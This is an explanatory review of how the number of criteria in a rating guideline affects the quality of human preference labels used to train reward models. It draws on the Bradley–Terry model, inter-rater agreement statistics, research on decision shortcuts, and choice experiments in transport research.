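# How many criteria human raters can weigh before preference labels degrade

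## Preference labels, criteria and what counts as degradation

Preference labelling means comparing two responses from a language model and recording which one is better. AI developers pay people to do this, collect tens of thousands of labels, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

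Raters, the people who judge a model's responses, usually have to weigh several criteria, such as accuracy, helpfulness, safety and readability, before giving a single verdict on which response is better. Each criterion a developer adds should, in principle, bring the label closer to what the developer wants from the model, but it also gives the rater more to look for and more to trade off. Past some number, the rater errors caused by extra criteria may outweigh the benefit of covering more of what the developer wants.

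### From two responses to a reward

In the usual routine, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer hires a vendor that supplies raters, and the two agree on written instructions, which are often long and full of corner cases and priorities. The rater then sees a prompt with two responses and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An eight-point scale has no middle, so the rater cannot declare a tie. Some projects instead collect a separate rating for each response, such as a score from 1 to 5, but developers mostly train on comparisons. They often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner, which may just be the less wrong of two incorrect responses.

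Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 labelled pairs from more than 6,400 raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five raters judged each pair, and they justified every choice in a sentence or two. For programming questions, raters had to follow the standard guideline and also check whether the code had enough comments and followed established style.

Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With a consistency parameter written out, it reads:

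P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ))

Here Δ is the difference in worth between the two responses, A minus B, and λ measures how closely the rater's choices follow that difference. As random error grows, λ falls, and at λ = 0 the rater is equally likely to choose either response. Most reward-model training sets λ to 1 and lets the scale of the scores adjust instead. Training raises the score of each preferred response relative to the rejected one until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

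Suppose A is better by one unit, so Δ = 1. If each rater independently chooses A with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², the chance that both choose A or both choose B.

| λ | Better response chosen | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |

Agreement between raters falls toward chance faster than accuracy does. At λ = 0.5, a rater still picks the better response five times in eight, but two such raters agree only slightly more often than chance. Labels with weak agreement can therefore still carry some information, provided the errors are random and there are many labels to average over.

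Only the product of λ and Δ matters, so the labels alone cannot separate the two. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states that doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, and either change turns a pair that raters labelled correctly 90% of the time into one they label correctly 75% of the time. Careless raters judging easy pairs can therefore look the same as careful raters judging close ones. If a project with ten criteria gets lower agreement than a project with three, that is no evidence about the effect of the number of criteria unless the raters judged the same pairs.

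Even when raters judge the same pairs, lower agreement does not prove that they have become less careful, because a new criterion can change Δ. Suppose A is more accurate and B has the better tone. A rater who has to count tone as well as accuracy may rightly find the two closer than before, and agreement then drops.

The source of the randomness is also open to question. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields the formula. Each rater adds a personal bias to the worth of each response and always picks the response with the higher total, and all raters' biases follow Gumbel distributions with the same spread. The shared spread is a strong assumption, and *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) replaces it with a separate consistency parameter for each rater. Health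 economists also let consistency depend on the task. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, for example, models it as a function of the type of question and its place in the sequence. The number of criteria is also a feature of the task, so the worry about too many criteria can be stated precisely as the claim that λ falls as the number rises.

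### Four counts that go by one name

"The number of criteria" can mean how many qualities the guideline lists, how many of them the two responses differ on, how many the rater actually considers, or how many separate scores the rater has to enter. Even with ten criteria in the guideline, two responses are easy to compare if they are alike on nine of them.

Guidelines may list far fewer criteria than the number of features on which responses differ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), 87 people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. The instructions listed no criteria and emphasised overall preference, and each rater entered one mark on a five-point scale. In one run of the analysis, a language model reduced the differences between responses to 12 features, three about the use of personal facts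 and nine about quality, framing and form. Nobody observed how many of these features the raters considered, but the number of headings and the relative length had the largest weights in a statistical model of 291 clear choices, which suggests that they influenced raters' preferences.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) provides better evidence on attention because it tracked what raters read. De Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred all the text on the screen, so raters had to move the mouse over a passage to read it. The task named only one criterion, helpfulness, and raters disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. A rater who never reaches the last paragraph cannot penalize a factual error there, however prominently the guideline lists accuracy.

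A rater's written justification is weak evidence that the criteria it mentions, such as accuracy, influenced the choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 raters chose between responses and then justified each choice on the next page. In one trial out of five, that page secretly showed the response they had rejected. The raters missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One rater praised the rejected response for being specific and accurate, though it contained plain factual errors.

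It also matters whether raters weigh criteria together or score them separately. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to make one overall choice between two research reports, considering usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question. The experts had to combine these four factors in their heads. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, also used four criteria, but their raters answered four separate questions about each document from a search engine, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a grade.

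### Signs that labels have degraded

The simplest sign of degradation is a fall in raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters give the same label. Two raters choosing at random between two options would agree half the time, so statisticians also correct for chance. The usual measure, kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If A and B win equally often, the three agreement rates in the table above become kappas of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.06. Cohen's kappa is used for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can be used for more.

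Correcting for chance agreement can mislead when nearly all labels fall into one category. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was exactly 0 because raters with those acceptance rates would agree 99.5% of the time by chance. Balanced A-or-B comparisons mostly avoid this problem, but anyone comparing a rare criterion, such as whether a response is dangerous, with a common one should look at both raw agreement and kappa.

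Two raters may give different labels because they make random errors, or because one cares more about tone and the other about accuracy. Each extra criterion gives them another way to disagree without either making an error. Showing each rater the same pair of responses twice helps distinguish these causes. Raters who repeat their own choices but contradict one another have different priorities, while raters who can't repeat their own choices are making errors, or at least have no settled preference.

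When raters score items instead of choosing between them, researchers measure reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items. Schmidt and colleagues found a reliability of 0.571 for a single rater's grade and 0.802 for the average of a panel. This gain is about what the standard formula for averaging independent raters predicts for three people. Averaging is a good way to reduce random error, but it doesn't reduce errors that all the raters share.

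Two further signs appear only when someone fits a statistical model to the choices. Suppose a response's worth is a weighted sum of its qualities, with a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on style. If raters become noisier overall, the estimated weights shrink together, say to 1 and 0.5, and accuracy still counts double. If raters stop considering style, its weight falls to 0, while the weight on accuracy may not change. More labels can make up for the general shrinkage, but not for a criterion that raters left out. Telling the two apart requires a model that lets consistency and tastes vary separately. *Guidance or Misdirection?* uses such a model to test whether feedback to respondents in a health survey changed how consistently they chose or what they valued.

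The last sign is a loss of validity, which means that the labels no longer measure what the guideline's writers intended. High agreement does not rule this out. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) warns that people who code survey answers can agree consistently on the wrong thing. If raters gave up on a list of eight criteria and picked the longer response every time, their agreement with each other and with themselves would rise to 100%, but the labels would record only which response was longer. To catch this, a developer needs a standard outside the labels, such as responses with planted errors or a slower verdict from specialists.

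### How well raters agree to begin with

Ordinary preference labels are not very consistent to begin with. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters judged 75 of their own pairs again three days after the main session, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this order, since a larger Δ should give steadier choices, but with 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, the gap could easily be due to chance. The failures to repeat a preference include switches to "about the same" as well as reversals.

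In the Bradley–Terry model, with no ties and equally hard pairs, 68% repeat agreement corresponds to a rater who picks the response that is better by their own standards about 80% of the time. These raters were judging answers to their own questions, so nobody was better placed to know what they wanted. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that each rater has a fixed bias and never wavers, since some of the randomness comes from within the individual rater.

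A smaller exercise in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared repeat agreement on an overall judgement and on single criteria. Raters scored how similar two responses were and later scored the same pairs again in reverse order. They gave the identical score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning. Lower agreement on overall similarity would be expected if merging criteria adds error, but a difference of two or three cases is far too small to establish this, and the raters were judging similarity rather than preference.

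Recent figures for agreement between expert raters cluster just above 70%. Lv and colleagues had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and report 71.4% raw agreement, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428, and unanimity on 57.8% of pairs. The pairs were close because the study kept only good reports. Kappa was higher for law (0.503) than for the arts (0.348). In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet agreement was 71%, so time and expertise evidently do not eliminate disagreement.

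Crowd workers do worse. de Langis and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 among raters who judged helpfulness alone, and those raters matched the pairs' existing labels 59% of the time. Wu's raters matched existing labels from the same collection 56.1% of the time. The low figure for helpfulness shows that naming a single criterion doesn't guarantee high agreement. "Helpful" may itself cover several criteria that each rater interprets differently.

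Other published numbers should be compared with care. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human raters of research ideas agreed exactly only 44.0% of the time, but a tie counted as a third answer, which makes exact agreement harder to reach. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, which looks far better than the other results, but they computed it after keeping the three labels on each pair that agreed most and discarding pairs where even those three lay far apart. Their figure therefore describes the cleaned dataset and is weak evidence of how often raters agree in their initial labels.

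Raw agreement starts near 71% and has a floor of 50%, so extra criteria could lower it by at most about 20 percentage points. A drop from 71% to 66% would be a serious loss, but to detect it reliably a developer would need roughly 1,350 pairs under each version of the guideline, with two raters on every pair. This estimate assumes independent pairs and the conventional 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level.

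## How a rater combines criteria, and which shortcuts appear as they multiply

Every criterion in a guideline gives the rater more work, but how much more depends on the stage of the judgement. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering a survey question into four stages: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement from them, and giving an answer. A rater does something similar, except that most of the evidence is on the screen rather than in memory. The rater reads both responses, looks for evidence on each criterion, remembers the results, weighs the criteria that conflict, and chooses.

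Reading takes about as long for ten criteria as for two, unless the rater has to reread the text. The search for evidence grows in proportion to the number of criteria, so six criteria and two responses require twelve checks. Some checks take a second (does it have headings?) and others take minutes (does the code run?), so one demanding criterion can take longer than five easy ones. Each criterion also adds a result to remember. Weighing the results could grow fastest, because three criteria form 3 pairs that the rater might have to trade off, six form 15 and ten form 45. A rater who uses fixed weights and a running total would avoid these pairwise comparisons.

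Raters can also compare options in two orders. Goh and Stevens (2021), in *Attribute-based choice*, describe a café that sells a small drink for $3.50 and a large one for $3.75. A customer can judge what each drink is worth from its size and price together and then compare the two values, or can compare size with size and price with price. The second order leaves less to remember, because the customer has to keep only the differences in mind. Payne (1982), in *Contingent Decision Behavior*, cites evidence that people use the second order more when they choose between options than when they rate options one at a time.

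### Why neither seven nor four is the limit

People usually trace the belief that we can handle about seven things at once to Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). The paper discusses three separate findings, none of which concerns how many criteria a person can weigh. Listeners can sort tones into about six classes of pitch without error, people can take in five or six dots at a glance, and they can repeat back a list of about seven items. Miller warned against treating these as a single limit and suspected that the shared number was a coincidence.

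A less famous part of the same article is closer to the rater's problem. It covers experiments in which people judged several attributes of one thing, with accuracy measured in bits (one bit is enough to tell two equally likely possibilities apart). People conveyed 1.9 bits when they judged how salty a solution was, and 2.3 bits in total when they judged saltiness and sweetness together. Two independent judgements would have conveyed about 3.8 bits. In the largest experiment, listeners rated six properties of a tone, each with five possible values, and conveyed 7.2 bits. That is 1.2 bits per property, enough to distinguish just over two of the five levels. As attributes were added, people conveyed more information in total but judged each attribute less accurately. Miller also cites an experiment with three attributes in which people reported an attribute more accurately if they knew beforehand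 which one to report.

Raters may well lose precision in the same way, but the numbers don't apply to them. Raters can reread a response, whereas the listeners had to answer after the tone had ended. Raters also only have to say which of two responses has more of something, while the listeners had to name an absolute level. Miller lists relative judgement first among the ways around the limit. He guessed that people can handle about ten perceptual dimensions at once, but added that no objective evidence supported the guess.

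Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues for a lower figure, three to five chunks and about four on average. A chunk is a group of ideas with strong links to one another and weak links to anything else in use, so a rater might store spelling, grammar and punctuation as the single chunk "writing quality". Cowan observes the limit only under strict conditions, which exclude tests where the material stays visible during recall, because people can then empty their memory and refill it. A rater with a written guideline beside the two responses can do the same. The rater can check accuracy, note that A is ahead, and go on to tone. If the rater keeps a running verdict in this way, the load on memory need not grow with the number of criteria.

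A rater may not be able to hold even four items in memory. Cowan also excludes tasks in which people store some items while working on others, and such tasks can be hard with only three items. A rater who tries to remember three earlier verdicts while checking a date is doing both. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults and treats capacity as varying between individuals.

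### Satisficing

Even a rater who could consider every criterion may not bother. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people lack the time and mental capacity to find the best option, so they search until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house satisfices by taking the first offer above a price they set in advance.

Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys in 1991. In the weak form, respondents still think about the question, but their search for relevant considerations is incomplete or biased. In the strong form, they skip the search and may, for example, give every item the same score. Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is harder and when respondents are less able or less motivated. *Satisficing*, a methods report from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, likewise holds that ability and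 motivation interact with the burden of the questions. Its findings suggest that satisficing can badly distort the correlations between answers, so adding respondents won't necessarily fix this.

On this account, labels don't start to degrade at any fixed number of criteria. A rested specialist with an hour to spend might handle ten criteria as well as nine, while four might be too many for a tired crowd worker. A weak satisficer might read response A, find nothing wrong with it, and choose it unless B has some obvious advantage. A strong satisficer might always choose the longer response.

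Better pay should help if raters trade effort against accuracy, as many decision researchers assume. Payne sets this view beside a rival one, in which some of these effects resemble optical illusions and people are mostly unaware of them. Some evidence supports the rival view. People often choose the gamble with the better chance of winning but offer more money for the one with the bigger prize, and higher stakes did not make this reversal rarer. If the reversal occurs because the form of the answer changes how much chances and prizes count, then raters who score each response from 1 to 5 may weigh accuracy and tone differently from raters who compare the same two responses.

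### The common shortcuts

The full method, weighted adding, is to score each response on every criterion, multiply each score by that criterion's weight, and add the results. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) use it as their benchmark because it takes the most effort and is the most accurate of the common decision rules. Shortcuts leave out part of this method.

A rater can choose between two responses based on the most important criterion. If accuracy comes first, the rater picks the response with fewer factual errors and considers tone only if the two are equally accurate.

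Under elimination by aspects, a theory Amos Tversky published in 1972, the first criterion varies from one choice to the next. A person picks a criterion at random, favoring important ones, and discards every option that fails it, then repeats this with other criteria until one option is left. A rater with four recipes might first discard the one that leaves the chicken undercooked, then the two that use an ingredient the user can't eat. With two responses, the first criterion that only one of them fails decides the choice.

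Equal weighting keeps all the criteria but ignores how much each matters. If response A is shorter, friendlier and better laid out, but only B is correct, A wins three to one. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) describes people who counted the dimensions in favour of each option, or ignored small differences, and sometimes chose badly as a result.

A rater can also ignore some criteria and weigh the rest properly, for example by never running the code but carefully balancing clarity against completeness. Choice researchers call this attribute non-attendance and have ways to measure it.

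These rules can do well. *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, an analysis of choices between two options, finds that deciding by the best cue alone works across many environments. When lesser cues can together outweigh the best one, mixtures of that rule and equal weighting do better. The first shortcut therefore suits a guideline with one dominant criterion, such as a ban on dangerous advice, much better than a guideline with eight criteria of similar weight.

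It is hard to infer from labels which rule a rater used. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that the multinomial logit model, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model, is a special case of elimination by aspects. Labels can therefore fit Bradley–Terry even if raters did not add up scores across criteria.

A shortcut can produce labels that no reward model can fit. Manzini and Mariotti (2011), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, describe a rule from Tversky's earlier work in which a person goes through the criteria in order and decides by the first one where the options differ by more than a fixed threshold. For example, a rater might pick the more accurate response if accuracy differs by more than one point, and otherwise pick the clearer one.

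| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 2 |
| Z | 7 | 3 |

The rater prefers Y to X and Z to Y for clarity, but X to Z for accuracy. No set of scores can represent this cycle, so training would treat it as random error, even though the rater followed one rule consistently. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people produce consistent, predictable cycles under suitable experimental conditions.

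### Six criteria, worked through

Suppose a guideline has six criteria with weights 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Response A is better on the first and the last three, and response B is better on the second and third. A rater who applies all six criteria gives A 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 and B 2 + 2 = 4, and so should prefer A.

| What the rater does | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighs all six criteria | A, 6 to 4 |
| Considers only criteria 1, 2 and 4 | A, 4 to 2 |
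| Considers only criteria 2, 3 and 5 | B, 4 to 1 |
| Considers only the three weightiest | B, 4 to 3 |
| Decides on criterion 1 | A |
| Counts all six equally | A, 4 to 2 |
| Eliminates by aspects | A in 60% of choices |

The last row assumes that whichever response is worse on a criterion fails it. The first criterion to come up therefore decides the choice, and the criteria that favour A carry 60% of the weight.

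Suppose two groups of raters can each manage three criteria. In the first group, every rater considers a random three. Of the 20 possible sets, ten favour A, four favour B and six tie. If raters break ties by tossing a coin, they choose A 65% of the time, and any two of them agree about 55% of the time. A majority vote among enough of these raters would still find the right answer.

In the second group, all the raters sensibly consider only the three weightiest criteria, so they agree perfectly on B and are wrong every time. Adding more raters would not help. Considering a fourth criterion would not be enough either, because it only ties the scores at 4 to 4. A takes the lead when the raters consider a fifth.

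The first group does better only because its raters skip different criteria. This is least likely to hold for criteria that are slow to check, since most raters have the same reason to skip them.

### What people did when researchers watched

In an experiment published in 1976, John Payne tested how people's methods of choosing change with the size of the task. People had to open envelopes on a board to learn about each option, and he asked them to think aloud, so he could follow their search as well as record their choice. He varied the number of options and the number of attributes describing each one.

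People's methods depended heavily on the number of options. With two options, people used methods in which a strength could make up for a weakness. With more, they used elimination by aspects or a rule that rejects any option below a minimum on some attribute. This pattern held for 17 of the 18 people in the study, but for only 14 of 25 in a later experiment by Payne and Myron Braunstein. The number of attributes had no visible effect on people's methods.

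Some summaries don't separate the effect of adding options from the effect of adding attributes. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, a study of bank loan officers, groups both under "task size" and describes a tendency to eliminate options quickly as either grows. The distinction matters a good deal for preference labelling because raters nearly always compare two responses, and Payne saw people weigh strengths against weaknesses when they had two options.

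Adding attributes can still affect how people choose. Richard Olshavsky also found no change of method as attributes increased, but people became more selective about which ones they processed. In his review, Payne reports that more information about the options generally made people's responses more variable and their choices worse, but increased their confidence. He suggests that selective attention may explain the first two effects. Together, these results make ignoring some criteria the most plausible shortcut for a rater comparing two responses under a long guideline. Raters may also feel better informed as their labels get worse, so asking them whether they have too many criteria may be unreliable.

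Most of these experiments involved consumer purchases in which every attribute was labeled, but a language model's response has no label for its accuracy. Slovic suggested that people tend to use only the information a display states outright, and discount or ignore whatever they have to remember, infer or convert. If raters do this, they will give too much weight to headings and length and too little to factual accuracy, which they have to work out. The number of criteria would then matter less than how many of them require inference.

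Researchers now run Payne's board on a computer. According to *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, the usual program is Mouselab, which reveals information as people ask for it. The blurred text that de Langis and colleagues used to follow raters' reading works the same way. Both methods show what a person looked at, which is only an upper limit on what the person considered, because people can look at information and give it no weight.

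### Working out weights from judgements

In policy capturing, a researcher has someone judge many cases described by the same cues, such as loan applicants with different incomes and debts, and then fits an equation that predicts the judgements from the cues. The size of each coefficient shows how much that cue counted. Slovic and colleagues list studies of loan officers, graduate admissions committees, military officers and trout hatchery workers. Simple weighted sums accounted for most of the predictable variation in these complex judgements.

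A good fit is weaker evidence of how a person thinks than it seems. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan pointed out that weighted sums fit well with almost any weights if more of each cue always points in the same direction and the data contain some error. The cues a person used are also hard to count. If complete answers are nearly always the helpful ones, the equation may put all the weight on completeness, and helpfulness will appear unused.

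Researchers can compare the cues people use with the cues they say they use, but people's accounts of their own judgements may be unreliable. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued from six experiments that people are unaware of what affects their judgements. Slovic and colleagues thought this criticism might go too far, because other researchers had validated such accounts against independent data. Wu's raters readily justified choices they had not made, which supports Nisbett and Wilson.

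The number of cues a person can use varies. Payne cites work by Ruth Phelps and James Shanteau, who found that people used more or fewer cues depending on how far the display broke the case down. A rater might therefore use only a few criteria when judging two whole essays and more when a form breaks the essays down by criterion.

People had trouble applying the correct weights consistently even when researchers had told them the rule. Slovic and colleagues report a comparison with motor skill, where someone can know exactly what to do and be unable to do it. People also fail to adjust properly for overlapping cues. If a guideline lists completeness, detail and helpfulness separately, a rater may reward the same extra paragraph three times.

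### Conflict between criteria

Ten criteria are easy to combine when one response is better on all of them, because even a rater who checks only one criterion will choose the same response as a rater who weighs all ten.

In the six-criterion example, the difference in worth between the responses is 6 − 4 = 2. If A were better on all six criteria, the difference would be 10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with a consistency of λ = 0.5, a rater chooses A 73% of the time in the first case and more than 99% in the second. If λ fell to 0.25, the rates would be 62% and 92%. Both cases have the same guideline and number of criteria, and differ only in whether the criteria conflict.

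Longer lists of criteria make conflict more likely. If each criterion favoured A or B with equal chance, independently of the rest, one response would be better on everything in 50% of pairs with two criteria, 25% with three, 3% with six and 0.2% with ten. Real criteria overlap, since a writer who knows the subject tends to be both accurate and clear, so one response should win on every criterion more often than this. How much more often will vary from one set of responses to another, which is one reason to doubt that a limit found on one project would hold on the next.

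An experimenter who adds criteria may also add conflict between them. Peron (2007), in *The Effects of Task Demands and Cognitive Resources on Information Acquisition*, objects that the standard theory of effort and accuracy does not properly separate a decision's complexity from its difficulty. A fair test of the effect of the number of criteria would hold the amount of conflict constant.

Shortcuts also look more accurate when many pairs have one option that is at least as good on every criterion. *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies* finds that, in the presence of error, the best-cue rule and similar rules predict little better than a naive model that relies on this kind of dominance. High average accuracy on a set of labelled pairs may therefore come mostly from pairs without conflict, and it is weak evidence of how raters handle pairs where the criteria conflict.

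When the criteria balance exactly, the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split. Slovic tested this by making people choose between options they valued equally. They consistently chose the option that was better on the more important dimension, which was easy to do and to defend. If raters do the same, they will agree strongly on pairs that should split them evenly, and the reward model will give the most important criterion more weight than the raters themselves would.

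## Choice experiments that vary the number of attributes

To test how many criteria people can handle, a researcher needs to control what each option is like. Economists do this with discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between invented options. A commuter might choose between a 40-minute journey for $3 and a 25-minute journey for $6. Time and cost are the journey's attributes, which correspond to a rater's criteria. The researcher varies the times and costs between tasks, then works out from the choices how much each attribute counts. According to the OECD's *Discrete choice experiments*, the method came out of transport and market research in the early 1980s. Health researchers now use it to learn which treatments patients prefer.

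Participants in a choice experiment make a single overall choice between options, as raters do in preference labelling, and analysts fit the same kind of model to the answers. But participants are shown the attributes of every option, whereas a rater has to work out whether a response is accurate. Also, no choice in the experiment is wrong, because the researcher wants to learn the participants' own tastes. Choice experiments can therefore show whether people choose less consistently as the number of attributes grows, but not whether they depart from a guideline.

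### Telling a change of taste from a loss of consistency

The standard model gives each option i a worth V, the weighted sum of its attributes, and adds a random error. If the errors follow Gumbel distributions with the same spread, then:

P(person chooses i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

The sum is over all the options offered, and μ is choice consistency, written as λ in the Bradley–Terry formula. The error variance is π²/(6μ²), so halving consistency quadruples the variance.

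An ordinary analysis holds μ constant across tasks, while the error-variance method lets it vary with the task's design. For example, an analyst might set μ = exp(θn), where n is the number of attributes added to the shortest version. If θ is 0, extra attributes don't change μ. If θ is −0.1, adding five attributes multiplies μ by 0.61, and people who picked the better of two options 73% of the time now do so 65% of the time.

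The choices reveal only the product of μ and the weights, so the analyst has to compare the weights on attributes that appear in both the short and the long version. These invented figures show how:

| Version | Weight per minute | Weight per dollar | Implied value of an hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes | −0.06 | −0.30 | $12 |
| Eight attributes, consistency halved | −0.03 | −0.15 | $12 |
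| Eight attributes, cost counts half as much | −0.06 | −0.15 | $24 |

The value of an hour stays at $12 if people only become less consistent. In the last row it doubles, but the method doesn't show whether people now care less about cost or some have stopped looking at it. The method works best when the researcher assigns people to the versions at random, since otherwise the two groups may have had different tastes from the start.

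Extra attributes can also make choices more consistent. If a survey omits reliability, one commuter may imagine a punctual bus and another a late one, and the analyst will record the difference between them as random error. Stating the reliability removes that error. Adding accuracy to a rating guideline could help in the same way if raters had been guessing whether it counted. The net effect of adding a criterion therefore depends on whether the reduction in guessing outweighs the extra effort for raters.

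### Surveys of travellers

DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, framed the problem as how complexity affects choice consistency. Most direct tests come from transport research, where several teams varied the number of attributes along with other features of the survey.

Hensher (2004), in *Identifying the Influence of Stated Choice Design Dimensionality on Willingness to Pay*, surveyed car commuters in Sydney using 16 versions of a survey. The versions differed in the number of choice tasks, options, attributes and levels (the values an attribute can take), and in how widely the levels ranged. Commuters who had more items to process put a higher average value on saving travel time, so the trade-off changed, as in the last row of the table. They may have given less attention to cost, but a higher weight on time would produce the same result.

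In *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005) varied the same five features in Chile and used the error-variance method. All five, including the number of attributes, affected how consistently people chose. Unlike Hensher, they found no systematic effect on what people would pay. This is closer to the pattern in the second row of the table, which is less harmful for a developer because more labels can make up for it.

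A similar British survey, reported in *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues, 2010), had more reassuring results. Complexity mattered less than the researchers had expected, and people chose more consistently in some of the more complex versions. The researchers concluded that respondents can cope with large numbers of attributes, options and tasks. They also mention the argument that a survey can be too simple if it leaves out information people need, which might explain the more consistent choices.

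In *Transport stated choice responses*, Arentze, Borgers and colleagues (2003) asked people in South Africa how they would travel to work, and varied the complexity of the task separately from the way the survey presented the options. Complexity affected data quality, but presentation did not. They also found no effect of literacy on data quality, so difficulty with reading is unlikely to be the main reason complex tasks gave different results.

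These surveys are decent evidence that the number of attributes can affect choices, but they don't establish a threshold or even a consistent direction for the effect. Sixteen versions are also few for separating the effects of five features, and an estimate for the number of attributes depends on how well the analyst accounts for the other four.

The British result probably understates how hard long lists would be for raters, because travellers could read every attribute off the page. On the other hand, the travel surveys also varied the number of options, while raters nearly always compare two. Findings about overall complexity may therefore partly reflect the extra options, which Payne found affect how people choose much more than extra attributes do.

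### Complexity as closeness

Another approach is to measure how hard each choice is, whatever the number of attributes. Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H = −Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ

Here πⱼ is the probability that someone picks option j, according to the estimated weights. Entropy is 0 when they are certain to pick one option and highest when they are equally likely to pick any of them.

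The number of attributes affects entropy only by changing the probability of choosing each response. Suppose response A is ahead of B by one unit, so a rater with a consistency of 1 picks A 73% of the time and the entropy is 0.58. If a new criterion also favours A by one unit, the probability rises to 88% and entropy falls to 0.37. If it favours B by one unit, the responses tie and entropy rises to 0.69, the maximum for two options. By this measure, adding the same criterion to a guideline makes some pairs easier to judge and others harder.

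Swait and Adamowicz expected people to choose most erratically at moderate levels of complexity. Easy choices need little effort, and in very hard ones the options are worth nearly the same, which they thought would also make choices less erratic. They tested this on ten datasets containing about 35,700 choices. Four recorded real decisions, such as which yogurt people bought and how they travelled to work in São Paulo, and six came from surveys on topics including apartments, orange juice and camp sites.

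Complexity had a statistically significant effect on consistency in eight of the ten sets. In four of these, the error variance was highest at moderate complexity, as predicted. In the other four, it fell steadily as choices became more complex. None of the eight showed error rising across the whole range of complexity, which does not fit the simple view that harder tasks produce noisier answers. One explanation, which Swait and Adamowicz take from Kevin Keller and Richard Staelin, is that people first respond to complexity by trying harder and become less effective only beyond some point.

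An earlier version of the work, *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior* (Swait and Adamowicz, 1996), reached a different conclusion about how error changes with complexity. It reported on six cases in which people chose almost at random when the choice was either very easy or very hard. In the later version, error either peaks at intermediate complexity or falls across the whole range. The evidence that complexity affects error is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of the relationship.

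These data cannot isolate the effect of the number of attributes. The data sets ranged from two attributes to 15, but every choice within a set had the same number, and the sets also differed in product, people and number of options. Swait and Adamowicz assumed that everyone in a set had the same tastes, and they acknowledge that differences in taste might explain some of the apparent change in consistency. Their model also assumes that people weigh all the attributes together, so it doesn't represent the shortcuts people may take in complex tasks.

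Entropy can also be a poor measure of difficulty. If two responses are identical except for a typo in one, they are worth almost the same, so entropy is near its maximum, yet any rater who spots the typo knows which is better. The theory in Shubatt and Yang's *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) handles this case better. It predicts that options are easier to compare when their features are more alike, and when one comes closer to being at least as good as the other on every feature. Researchers can also measure difficulty by asking people. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, respondents rated how hard they found each choice, because measures such as entropy are only proxies for the difficulty people feel. But Payne's findings on overconfidence are a reason to treat such ratings with caution.

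### What people look at

Choices may become less consistent because people weigh every attribute carelessly, or because they ignore some and weigh the rest well. The loss of consistency doesn't show which happened. To detect the second shortcut, called attribute non-attendance, researchers can ask people which attributes they ignored, infer it from their choices with a statistical model, or record their eye movements.

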